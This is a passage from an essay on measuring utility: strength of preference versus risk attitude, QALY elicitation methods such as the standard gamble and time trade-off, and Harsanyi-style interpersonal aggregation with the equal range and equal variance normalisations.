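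This story lets us keep identifying utility with strength of desire, but how much she values a sum of money now depends on how she got it, so √x is no longer her utility function. The story also implies different choices about other gambles. She would turn down a free 10% chance of $10,000 to avoid the likely disappointment, whereas someone with utility √x would value that chance at $100. More elaborate stories about disappointment might fit her choices better, but an analyst who can redescribe outcomes freely can make almost any pattern of choice fit.

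### Comparing differences directly

If we can't use gambles to separate how much she wants money from how she feels about risk, the obvious alternative is to ask her how much she wants money without involving risk. We ask her to name the sum at which her preference for $10,000 over that sum is as strong as her preference for that sum over nothing. She should say $2,500 on the diminishing-value account and $5,000 on the risk-aversion account.

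Fishburn describes the same procedure for sums up to $100. If the person answers $40, then the value of $40 is halfway between those of $0 and $100. Further questions find the midpoint between $0 and $40, the midpoint between $40 and $100, and so on until the curve is complete. Again, only the zero and unit are arbitrary. Ragnar Frisch in 1926, Oskar Lange in 1934 and Franz Alt in 1936 each found axioms for comparisons of this kind, which gave v as rigorous a basis as von Neumann and Morgenstern later gave u. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published another set of axioms in 1971.

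The axioms govern a relation between pairs of outcomes, "the preference for x over y is stronger than the preference for z over w". They have to guarantee a function v for which this holds exactly when

v(x) − v(y) > v(z) − v(w).

Some sets of answers don't fit any such function. Suppose someone's preference for $10 over $0 is stronger than their preference for $110 over $100, and their preference for $20 over $10 is stronger than their preference for $120 over $110. Adding the two inequalities shows that their preference for $20 over $0 must be stronger than their preference for $120 over $100. If they deny this, no v fits their answers. So judgments of strength can be inconsistent, just as choices can.

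Direct comparison also needs a rich set of outcomes. With only three outcomes, A, B and C, a person may report preferring A to B more strongly than B to C. Values of 3, 1 and 0 fit this report, but so do 10, 1 and 0. Lotteries avoid this problem because probabilities vary continuously. The probability at which the person is indifferent between B and a lottery over A and C can fix B's exact position between them. Fishburn notes that on a finite list of outcomes, direct comparison fixes v up to the choice of zero and unit only if the values are evenly spaced or if we add other outcomes to compare them with. Sums of money can usually serve as the added outcomes.

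Most economists of the ordinalist period would have rejected the whole procedure, because judgments of strength of preference rest on introspection and no market transaction reveals them. Fishburn reports that early proponents defended such comparisons by arguing that people make them all the time. Both points seem partly right to me, but I don't think either settles the matter. The fact that people commonly make these comparisons shows that they understand the question, but their answers need checking because they rely on introspection.

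Choices without risk can also yield a cardinal scale. Fishburn points out that if the value of a bundle of goods is the sum of separate values for each good, the trades a person will make between the goods can fix those values up to the choice of zero and unit. There are therefore at least three ways to get a cardinal scale (from gambles, direct judgments and trades), and no theorem guarantees that they give the same one. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that economists kept using cardinal scales for risk, choices over time, social welfare and quality of life, but held that each scale should be used only in its own domain.

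### Separating value from attitude to risk

In *Relative Risk Aversion*, Dyer and Sarin (1982) argue that the usual measures of risk attitude mix up how strongly a person prefers some outcomes to others with how she feels about taking risks. They instead define risk attitude by comparing u with v, rather than u with money. Someone who ranks lotteries by expected v is risk-neutral in this relative sense, even if she turns down many gambles that would pay well on average.

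The table applies this to the person with utility √x. Each row lists a different possible answer to the midpoint question and a simple power function that fits it.

| Sum she judges halfway between nothing and $10,000 | v(x) | u in terms of v | Attitude to risk, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | x | v^(1/2) | Averse |
| About $3,970 | x^(3/4) | v^(2/3) | Mildly averse |
| $2,500 | x^(1/2) | v | Neutral |
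| $625 | x^(1/4) | v² | Seeking |

Her choices among gambles are the same in every row. In the last row she is a risk seeker who looks cautious because the value of extra money falls quickly for her. A risk-neutral person with her tastes would sell the coin toss for $625, but she won't sell it for less than $2,500.

We can also test for neutrality without plotting two curves. *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which we may read u as a measure of strength of preference. The key assumption is that when two gambles pay the same amount if an event turns out a certain way, the strength of preference between them doesn't depend on that amount.

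Suppose we raise the heads prize in a coin toss from $2,500 to $10,000. If tails pays nothing, this raises E√x from 25 to 50. If tails pays $10,000, it raises E√x from 75 to 100. The gain is 25 both times, so a person whose strength of preference follows E√x should want the improvement equally in both cases. Under the squared rule, the improvement is worth $1,875 when tails pays nothing and $4,375 when tails pays $10,000. We would expect this difference from someone who dislikes risk, since the larger prize makes the first gamble more uneven and turns the second into a sure thing. The two explanations therefore disagree only about how *strongly* she prefers one gamble to another, which a choice between gambles doesn't reveal.

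### Measuring both functions in the same people

Several researchers have measured u and v in the same people and found that they differ. Keller compared them in 29 cases and found that they matched in only three. Ten showed relative risk aversion, and one person could have different relative risk attitudes for different kinds of outcome.

*The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* used a larger sample, measuring in two consecutive years how 253 farmers valued different prices for their produce and how they chose when prices were risky. If u and v were the same scale, a graph of one against the other would be a straight line. The data clearly ruled this out and favoured an exponential curve. Most of the farmers were risk seekers relative to their own values, like the person in the last row of the table. The average attitude did not change detectably between the two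 years, but a farmer's score in one year was a poor predictor of their score in the next, so it is hard to say how much of each score was a lasting trait and how much was error.

These results seem to favour a separate attitude to risk, but there is a problem with the usual way of measuring u. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that the classical studies all assumed that people maximise expected utility, and that under this assumption different ways of eliciting u from gambles give different curves for the same person. In 1983 McCord and de Neufville found that these differences were as large as those between u and v. A difference between u and v may therefore show only that the gambles measured u badly.

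Abdellaoui and colleagues replaced expected utility with prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. For a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise, it gives the value

w(p)·U(x) + (1 − w(p))·U(y),

where w(p) is the weight that the person attaches to the probability. Expected utility is the special case in which w(p) = p. Earlier experiments suggest that on average a probability of 1/3 gets a weight of about 1/3, while a probability of 2/3 gets only about 0.51. A person can therefore be cautious without any curve in U. If someone gave a 50% chance a weight of 0.25, which would be extreme, U(x) = x would explain why they found the coin toss for $10,000 as good as $2,500. Unlike the squared rule, this explanation breaks the independence axiom, so other gambles can expose it.

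The experimenters recruited 50 economics students in France and dropped three who gave erratic answers. They first used Wakker and Deneffe's method, which works however a person weighs probabilities, to find six equal steps in utility. For the first step, each student considered a gamble with a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and a two-thirds chance of 2,000. The student then named the larger sum that would have to replace the 5,000 to make up for cutting the 2,000 to 1,000. Next, the students judged strength of preference directly. They used the first step from the gambles as a standard and repeatedly named the sum whose advantage over the previous sum felt equally strong. The table gives the average sums in francs, at about six to the dollar.

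| Equal steps above 5,000 | From gambles | From direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 (shared) |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the columns was statistically significant. In both columns the steps get longer, which indicates diminishing value. If the students had valued every franc equally, the sixth sum would have been about 23,300 francs, and if their values had followed the square root of the sum, it would have been about 34,100. The averages fall between these, so on this evidence neither of the pure explanations of the coin toss describes a typical student.

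To check that the gambles had captured real preferences, the experimenters asked 34 of the students what guaranteed sums would be as good as various gambles. Gambles with a one-third chance of the better prize gave the same utility curve as before. Gambles with a two-thirds chance gave a much more sharply curved one when the analysis assumed expected utility. They agreed with the other results once the analysis gave a two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51 instead of two-thirds.

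The correction changes the ratios considerably. On average, students found 13,329 francs as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their sixth sum (26,810 on average) and a one-third chance of 5,000. Under expected utility, the step from 5,000 to 13,329 is then twice as large as the step from 13,329 to the sixth sum. Under prospect theory the two steps are almost equal, and they are also roughly equal in the averages from direct judgment. Applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern formula to these answers would therefore have given a ratio that was invariant, at 2, but wrong about how much the students said they wanted the money.

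### How much agreement would prove

The evidence for this agreement is weaker than the statistics may suggest. The tests found no significant difference, but with 47 people whose answers varied widely, they could have missed a moderate one. All five of the directly judged sums that could differ were higher than their counterparts, the last by about 12%. The researchers attribute this to the extra attention that the first two sums got as anchors, and to errors that carry over from one answer to the next. They compared group averages because tests on individuals gave no significant results, and they applied the same probability weights to everyone. The choices were hypothetical because few research budgets could cover real payments of thousands of francs.

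The two methods may also be less independent than they seem. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that students answer Wakker and Deneffe's questions by asking themselves how strongly they prefer one sum to another and weighing this against the loss of the 1,000 francs. If so, students rely on the same feeling in both methods. That would explain the agreement and even support the idea that choices express strength of preference, but it would not confirm that the feeling is accurate. The questions comparing gambles with sure sums are a better check, because a shortcut that works for one type of question is less likely to produce the same curve in the other.

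If larger studies confirmed the result, analysts could use the results of either method to estimate those of the other, and could treat direct judgments as evidence where choices are erratic. For people who fit the result, it would be reasonable to say that a ratio of utility differences, corrected for probability weighting, measures how much more they want one thing than another. This would be an empirical finding about people and money, not a consequence of the axioms, and it would need new evidence for other outcomes and other kinds of agent.

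It would not justify the original identification either. The students broke the independence axiom, so they had no von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, and their judgments matched a different kind of scale. For an agent who obeys every axiom, the squared rule is still possible, and only evidence other than her choices among lotteries could rule it out.

Agreement between risky choices and strength of preference would not supply a zero point either. Even if the woman with the coin toss wants the first $2,500 exactly as much as the next $7,500, she can call $10,000 twice as good as $2,500 only if she measures both from receiving nothing.

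## Health states scored between death and full health

Health economists score each state of health on a scale whose baseline, being dead, is 0 and on which full health is 1. They multiply the score by the number of years a person spends in that state to get quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. Ten years in a state with a score of 0.5 come to five QALYs, the same as five years in full health, so people describe the state as half as good as full health. The scores matter in practice because economists judge treatments partly by what each extra QALY costs.

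For one person, "half as good" passes the invariance test. Fixing two anchors turns the score into a ratio of differences,

score = (u(state) − u(dead)) / (u(full health) − u(dead)),

where the state and full health last equally long. *An exploration of methods for obtaining 0 = dead anchors* uses this formula to convert ratings. Suppose someone rates a state at 60 out of 100, full health at 95 and being dead at 10. The score is 50/85, or about 0.59. (Adding up the QALYs of different patients takes a further assumption, that the step from death to full health is equally large for everyone.)

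### Why death?

As with the desserts, another baseline would give other ratios, but there is a better reason to set death at zero than there is for most baselines. *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) treats the utility of living T years in state Q as a product, H(Q) × G(T), where H is the score of the state and G is the value of the time. If T is 0, the product is 0 for every state, which makes sense because it can't matter how healthy someone is for no time. Adding a constant to every utility would leave all choices unchanged, but the utilities would no longer have this product form. So if the product form is right, death is a natural zero, as absolute zero is for temperature.

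But the product form implies that someone who would accept a 30% risk of death to escape ten years in a health state would accept the same risk to escape twenty years in it. A person who could put up with severe pain for a month but not for a decade may well have preferences that violate this.

The scale also works only for people who will trade life for health. *QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) excluded two of its 99 students because they would not give up any years of life. Someone who prefers full health to back pain but would accept no risk of death to be cured violates the continuity axiom, and a gamble can only score her back pain at 1, the same as full health.

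### Three ways to find the score

The *standard gamble* measures the indifference probability of the expected-utility theorem, with full health and death as the two prizes. A person imagines living with back pain for the rest of her life. A treatment would restore full health with probability p and otherwise kill her at once, and the interviewer varies p until she is indifferent between taking the treatment and living with the pain. If she is indifferent at p = 0.7, life with back pain scores 0.7. This method needs no assumption about how she values extra years, because the back pain and the cure last equally long and G(T) cancels. But it assumes that she maximises expected utility, and in particular that she treats a 70% chance as 70%.

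The *time trade-off* involves no risk. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with back pain, with death following in both cases. If the answer is seven, the score is 7/10. This assumes that every year counts equally. Otherwise the score should be G(7)/G(10), where G(t) is the value of a lifespan of t years. If that value grew with the square root of t, the score would be 0.84.

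On a *rating scale*, people place each state between two end points, which in *Health state utilities for non small cell lung cancer* were 0 for immediate death and 100 for perfect health. They don't have to give anything up to get a better state, so the method has to assume that equal distances on the scale stand for equal differences in value. That assumption is doubtful because people like to spread their answers over the whole scale, so the rating of one state depends on which others are on the list, as Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2008) explain in *Health Utility Bias*. They cite an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group to rate how large 9 is and another to rate 221, and 9 got the higher rating. Presumably 9 seems large among one-digit numbers and 221 seems small among three-digit numbers.

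All three methods have been widely used. *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) covers 164 articles from 1966 to 1999. The time trade-off accounted for 40% of the measurements in those articles, rating scales for 31% and the standard gamble for 29%.

### States worse than death

Some people would rather die than live in certain states, so those states need negative scores. The ordinary time trade-off can't produce them, since nobody can live a negative number of years. *Time trade-off* describes the most common remedy. The interviewer first asks whether the person would prefer immediate death to the state. If so, the interviewer then asks the person to compare immediate death with a life that includes some time in the state and some in full health.

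In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, that life consisted of 10 − x years in the state followed by x healthy years. If it is exactly as good as death, then

(10 − x)·H + x = 0, and so H = −x/(10 − x).

Someone who needs five healthy years to make up for five years in a bad state scores the state at −1, while someone who needs nine and three quarter healthy years to make up for three months in it scores it at −39.

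A few scores of −39 would dominate any average, so the Canadian researchers followed common practice and replaced each negative score v with v/(1 − v), which turns −39 into −0.975. This is not a positive affine transformation. Scores of −3 and −1 become −0.75 and −0.5, so a state that was three times as far below death as another is now only one and a half times as far below. Positive scores are unchanged, so the ratio between a gain above death and a loss below it depends on an adjustment that the researchers chose for convenience.

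*Time to tweak the TTO* warns that, even without the adjustment, the positive and negative scores may not lie on one scale, because they come from different tasks. *The effects of lead time and visual aids in TTO valuation* points to a gap around zero in the data from a large British study, although a continuous scale should have none.

A later method puts ten healthy years before the bad state, so that people have something to give up. If ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state are as good as T healthy years alone, the score is (T − 10)/10. The formula gives scores both above and below zero, but according to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, the wording of the task badly affected people's answers. The composite method therefore keeps the ordinary question for states better than death and adds the healthy years only for states worse than death.

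The lowest possible score in a composite time trade-off is −1, because nobody can give up more than the ten extra years. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh used this method to interview 150 members of the Dutch public about six health states (*Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, 2022), and 13% of the answers were exactly −1. The average for the worst state, with extreme problems of every kind, was −0.68. It would probably have been lower if people could have given up more years.

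### The same states by different methods

A person's scores for the same state usually differ between methods, though they would agree if the methods' assumptions held. The 97 remaining students in Lipman and colleagues' study imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years to live, and valued three states by both the gamble and the trade-off. The table gives their average scores, along with corrected scores that I discuss below.

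| State | Gamble | Trade-off | Gamble, corrected | Trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight trouble moving about and with usual activities | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.492 |
| Moderate trouble moving about, slight trouble with usual activities, slight pain | 0.706 | 0.605 | 0.456 | 0.442 |
| Moderate trouble moving about and with usual activities, slight trouble with self-care, severe pain | 0.518 | 0.390 | 0.319 | 0.279 |

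van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, got the same order from 43 people who valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis. The gamble gave the higher average for every state.

Doctor and colleagues pooled 27 studies and found that ratings were lower than gamble scores by 0.23 standard deviations (1,318 people). In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, for example, cancer patients' ratings were below their gamble scores for every state. In the pooled studies, ratings differed from trade-off scores by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant (2,206 people), so the results only partly support the reputation of rating scales for giving the lowest scores of all.

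They argue that ratings pooled over many studies can serve as a benchmark for judging which method is wrong, because the distortions in ratings depend on the list of states and should largely cancel when the lists differ. By that benchmark, the trade-off gives scores that are about right and the gamble gives scores that are too high. But they concede that ratings may have a constant bias that nobody has discovered, and if so, the trade-off could share it.

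### Do later years count for less?

The traditional explanation is that the time trade-off makes scores too low. If people care less about distant years, they will readily give up the last few years of life, and the formula will give the health state a lower score than their dislike of it justifies. The standard gamble doesn't have this problem, so its scores are higher.

This explanation fits the students' averages very well. If the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.7, the trade-off scores of 0.665, 0.605 and 0.390 become 0.75, 0.70 and 0.52, almost exactly the gamble scores. If this explanation were complete, there would be one underlying scale, which the trade-off formula measures incorrectly.

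Direct measurements of how people value years give it much less support. When Lipman and colleagues corrected the trade-off only for each student's own valuation of years, the first score fell from 0.665 to 0.611, further from the gamble. van Osch and colleagues found that the value of years was close to linear on average. In the Dutch interviews, Lipman and colleagues classified 37% of people as giving more weight to earlier years and 49% as giving more to later ones. van der Pol and Roux, in *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, put the average adjustment at only about 0.03. Bleichrodt cites several studies in which later years counted for less, so the effect may be real in some groups, but it is a weak explanation for a gap that appears almost everywhere.

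Bleichrodt also objects that, in several studies, trade-off scores matched people's preferences about health better than gamble scores did. That would be impossible if people maximised expected utility and the two scores differed only because the trade-off makes an extra assumption about years, so the gamble must have faults of its own.

### Distorted probabilities and loss aversion

One source of error in the standard gamble is probability weighting, which also affected the French students' gambles for money. People usually give too little weight to chances above roughly 0.35, and most answers to the standard gamble are above that. In Bleichrodt's example, someone names a probability of 0.70 but gives it a weight of only 0.55. The state's true score is then 0.55, so the gamble's score of 0.70 is too high.

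Another is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Suppose a person takes back pain, with score H, as her starting point. The treatment offers a gain of 1 − H with probability p and a loss of H with probability 1 − p. If losses count λ times as much as gains, and she takes probabilities at face value, she is indifferent when

p·(1 − H) = λ·(1 − p)·H.

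The median λ among the students was 2. With that value, an answer of 0.75 implies a score of 0.6.

Loss aversion also affects the trade-off, because giving up years is a loss. If someone finds seven healthy years as good as ten with back pain, the trade-off gives back pain a score of 0.7. If λ is 2 and every year counts equally, correcting for loss aversion lowers that to 7/13, or about 0.54. Bleichrodt adds that people give extra weight to the unit they answer in, which in the trade-off is years, so they are even more reluctant to give years up. Both effects raise the trade-off's scores, but other biases lower them, and he suggests that the upward and downward biases may roughly cancel. The gamble's biases mostly raise its scores.

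### Measuring years without trusting probabilities

To correct the scores, researchers need to know how each person values years, and ordinary gambles would bring the distorted probabilities back in. Wakker and Deneffe's method of equal steps, known as the trade-off method, avoids this and works for years as it does for money. (It is not the time trade-off.) Suppose a patient has one of two forms of a disease. Treatment A gives her 20 years if she has the first form and 5 if she has the second. Treatment B gives only 3 years for the second form, and she finds it as good as A if it gives 24 for the first. If w is the weight that she attaches to having the first form, then

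w·(G(24) − G(20)) = (1 − w)·(G(5) − G(3)).

The interviewer then raises A's 20 years to 24. If she now answers 29 years, the right-hand side is unchanged, so going from 24 to 29 years is worth as much to her as going from 20 to 24, whatever w is.

Lipman and colleagues used the method to find how each student valued years gained and years lost. By itself, the method neither scores health states nor removes loss aversion, so they used other questions to measure λ and the probability weights. With all three corrections, the gap between the gamble and the trade-off shrank to 0.04 or less and was no longer significant, as the table shows. This result is encouraging, but it depends on how the answers are analyzed. A gap of about 0.1 remained when the researchers fitted standard mathematical curves to the students' answers instead of using the answers directly.

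The correction also depends on which outcome people treat as their starting point. Van Osch and colleagues corrected the gamble scores in several ways. If people start from death, so that every outcome is a gain, the corrected scores agree with the ordinary trade-off scores. If they start from the health state itself, the corrected scores fall well below the trade-off scores, which must then be too high, like the uncorrected gamble scores. Van Osch and colleagues favour the second reading, partly because their instructions asked people to imagine the health state as their status quo. Doctor and colleagues also corrected the gamble for loss aversion, but their corrected scores fell to the level of the ratings, which suggests that the ordinary trade-off needs no correction.

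The starting point matters even more for states scored below zero. Lipman and colleagues corrected the worst state's average score from −0.68 to −0.94 under one assumption about the starting point and to −3.41 under another, though individual values varied so widely around −3.41 that a few people may account for much of it. They also showed people their own scores and let them change any that looked wrong. The average for the worst state moved only to −0.72, so the corrections may go too far.

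### One claim, several values

A treatment that cured the mildest state in the table for ten years would gain 2.5 QALYs by the gamble, 3.35 by the trade-off, and about 5.1 by the corrected trade-off, all from the same 97 students. The official Dutch score for that state is 0.876, which makes the gain only 1.24, although that score comes from a different sample and procedure. The choice among these figures could easily determine whether the treatment is judged worth its price.

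Changing the zero or the unit cannot reconcile these figures, because they are all on a scale with death at 0 and full health at 1. The claim that the state is "half as good as full health" is meaningful in the technical sense, and the standard gamble would show whether it was true for someone who obeyed the axioms. For the people in these studies, the answer depends on which question the interviewer asks and which theory of their mistakes the analyst uses to correct their responses.

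## Adding the utilities of two people or two selves

Adding up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) across patients assumes that the difference in utility between death and full health is the same for everyone. Patients' choices cannot confirm this assumption, because each patient chooses only between their own prospects. The same problem arises when adding the utilities of any two agents.

Suppose outcome A has utility 10 for Ann and 0 for Bob, while outcome B has utility 0 for Ann and 6 for Bob. The sum is 10 for A and 6 for B, so A seems better overall. If we double every number on Bob's scale, he still accepts and refuses the same gambles, but B's sum rises to 12 and exceeds A's.

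Bob's zero makes no difference here, since adding 100 to all his utilities raises both sums by 100, but his unit does. A ratio of differences in one agent's utilities stays the same when we rescale them, but the ratio of Ann's gain from A to Bob's gain from B, (10 − 0)/(6 − 0), changes if we rescale one person's utilities without the other's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, conclude that two people's utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

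To add Ann's and Bob's utilities, we need to know how many of her units equal one of his. If one of Bob's original units counts for more than 1⅔ of Ann's, B has the higher total, and if it counts for less, A does. We can't work out how the units compare from Ann's choices or Bob's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare took adding up welfare for granted, and credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. The better known of his arguments appeared in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

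The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017). There is a fixed group of people, a ranking of lotteries for each person by how good they are for that person, and one overall ranking of lotteries.

- The overall ranking obeys the expected-utility axioms.
- Each person's ranking obeys them too.
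- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore orders lotteries by the expected value of a weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where each u is one person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and each weight w is positive.

To see why, suppose Ann and Bob face another outcome, X, with utility 5 for Ann and 3 for Bob. Each of them finds X as good as a coin toss between A and B, so by the third premise X and the toss are equally good overall. By the first premise, the overall utility of X is therefore halfway between those of A and B. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so overall utility depends only on the pair of individual utilities and changes linearly between any two pairs. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant) has these properties. *Social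 Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) gives a short proof along these lines. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which others corrected.

The theorem establishes that weights exist but does not determine their values. If we double Bob's scale, his weight halves and the overall ranking stays the same. A choice could reveal the exchange rate between Ann's units and Bob's, but it would have to be made by whoever does the overall ranking, not by Ann or Bob. A planner who finds A and B equally good must give one of Bob's units 1⅔ times the weight of one of Ann's. Another planner could give one of Ann's units a hundred times the weight of one of Bob's and still satisfy all three premises.

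Coulhon and Mongin explain that the original theorem can't express the requirement that the planner treat people alike, because it concerns a single set of preferences and doesn't say what happens to the weights if those preferences change. They therefore study rules that turn any set of utility functions into a planner's function. If the rule must give the same result when two people swap functions, the weights are equal. But the rule applies these weights to whatever numbers it receives, so someone must already have put Ann's and Bob's numbers into a common unit.

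Critics have also attacked the premises. A planner who finds A and B equally good may still prefer to toss a coin between them, because the toss gives both Ann and Bob a chance. The first premise rules out this preference. Greaves reports that, for reasons like this, several writers doubt whether the expected-utility axioms suit an overall ranking.

### Whether the sum is a sum of welfare

Amartya Sen objected that a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not be a sum of welfare, and John Weymark later formalised the objection. Suppose two people choose between gambles by the expected value of √x, where x is the dollars they receive, although each dollar adds equally to their welfare. Suppose also that the planner weights their utilities equally. Giving one of them $10,000 produces the same total welfare as giving each $5,000, but the utilities add up to 100 in the first case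 and about 141 in the second, so the planner prefers the even split. All of Harsanyi's premises hold, yet the planner's preference is not utilitarian, because utilitarianism ranks the two outcomes equally.

Sen said that he judged welfare by introspection and had no duty to make his judgments match anyone's choices between gambles. Harsanyi thought it absurd to guide every policy by the utilities derived from such choices and then refuse to call them welfare. He called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

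Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is a "semantic storm in a teacup", because the word "welfare" was never precise enough for Sen's question to have an answer. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which is meant. Similarly, people before the 1940s could say which lives were better without having a precise meaning for how much better. Harsanyi chose a precise meaning consistent with what they already said, then showed that a weighted form of utilitarianism is true in that sense.

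Greaves's case is stronger if no other measure of welfare fits ordinary usage well. She considers counting the distinct steps of happiness between two states, measuring a quantity in the brain, and adding up separate values for things like health and housing, and finds difficulties with each. Another possible measure is to ask people directly how strong their preferences are. The French students could answer such questions, and the farmers' answers differed from what their gambles implied. Greaves could reply that we can't tell from introspection what such answers measure. But if the answers proved stable and predicted other things about people, welfare might turn out to have had a definite size all along, and Sen's objection would be strong again.

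*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves versions of Harsanyi's result for both von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and Franz Alt's strength-of-preference scale, and shows that the two scales must coincide under its axioms. This could mean that economists can estimate strength of preference from gambles, or that one of the axioms is too strong. The evidence from the farmers favours the second reading, unless the gambles mismeasured their utility.

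Weymark's *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) examines a different defence of Harsanyi, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark grants that it draws on a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not think it fully answers their objections.

Even if Harsanyi were completely right in this dispute, that would not settle the exchange rate between the two utilities. Greaves treats the weights as a separate matter and accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* sum.

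### Setting the exchange rate

One popular convention, equal range, gives each person's worst outcome a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from Harsanyi's theorem and look for conditions that would fix the weights this way. They require the planner's ranking to stay the same when people swap preferences. They also relax one of two demands made by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If they relax the demand that the planner ignore preferences about unavailable options, the range covers every conceivable alternative. If they instead relax the demand that removing an option leave the ranking of the others unchanged, the range covers only the options on offer.

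The choice of range can decide whether someone lives or dies. Peitler and Schlag borrow an example about five kindergarten children. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the range covers only x and y, each child gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so x wins by 4 to 1. If it also covers possible outcomes in which one of the other children dies, 1,000 toys scores almost as high as 1,001, and y wins by nearly 5 to 4.

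Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues argue instead for equal variance, which rescales utilities so that everyone's scores are equally spread around their average. The two methods disagree in this example. Cara and Dan face four outcomes, and both already use a scale from 0 to 10, so under equal range we can add their numbers directly. For equal variance, we first divide each person's numbers by their standard deviation, which is 5 for Cara and about 3.94 for Dan.

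| Outcome | Cara | Dan | Sum under equal range | Sum under equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2.25 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 2.54 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.27 |

A ranks higher if we scale Cara's and Dan's scores to have equal range, but B does if we scale them to have equal variance. Cara finds every outcome either wonderful or terrible, so her scores have a large spread, and equalizing the variance shrinks her unit more than Dan's.

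Both methods are sensitive to things that seem irrelevant. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) repeats Arrow's 1951 point that equal range is sensitive to options nobody would pick. If we add an outcome E that is as bad as C for Dan and has utility −10 for Cara, Cara and Dan both prefer A to E, but Cara's range doubles, so A now scores 1.1 and B scores 1.5. Equal variance is sensitive to duplicates. If we list B three times, in versions that differ only in the colour of the wallpaper, the standard deviations change to about 4.71 and 4.28, and A narrowly beats B.

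A better formula won't remove all such problems. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post that describes work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, reports that they found no clearly best way to rescale each function separately. It adds that no method of this general kind is both independent of irrelevant alternatives and acceptable in other basic respects, and that none is immune to lying. A fixed range does stop anyone from outweighing the others by reporting enormous utilities, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out. But Dan could still make B tie with A by pretending to find A as bad as C.

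Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues defend equal variance as giving everyone an "equal say", which is a reasonable aim for a vote. But an equal say gives someone who hardly cares what happens as much influence as someone with everything at stake. This is a deeper reason to doubt that either method measures who gains more.

Economists often use money as a common unit and add up what people would pay. Peitler and Schlag show that the result depends on the choice of money as the unit. To adapt their figures, suppose a book is worth $3 to Ann and 50 cents to Bob, and we must choose between giving Ann a book and giving Bob $2. Ann's gain is larger when measured in dollars, by 3 to 2, but Bob's is larger when measured in books, by 4 to 1.

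The remaining approach is to judge people's welfare directly. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. He suggests estimating a single function for everybody that gives a person's utility from their circumstances and psychological characteristics. Two such judgments can set the ratio between two people's utility scales. If we think that Ann in A is as well off as Bob in B, and that Ann in B is as badly off as Bob in A, then her gain of 10 from B to A equals his gain of 6 from A to B, and the two outcomes tie.

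Harsanyi admits that we often get these judgments wrong, especially about people from other cultures, and that we may be unable to make some of them at all. He doubts that he could tell whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim. But he insists that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. That seems right if there is a fact to be mistaken about. Two careful judges who knew everything about Ann's and Bob's choices could still disagree about the exchange rate, and would need other evidence to settle it.

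Harsanyi's second theorem similarly requires comparisons between people. It imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society and who ranks being Ann in A against being Bob in B. The observer's choices reveal only the observer's own exchange rate between Ann's utility and Bob's. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) explicitly assumes a single ranking that includes comparisons between people, and derives the overall ranking from it.

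### Earlier and later selves

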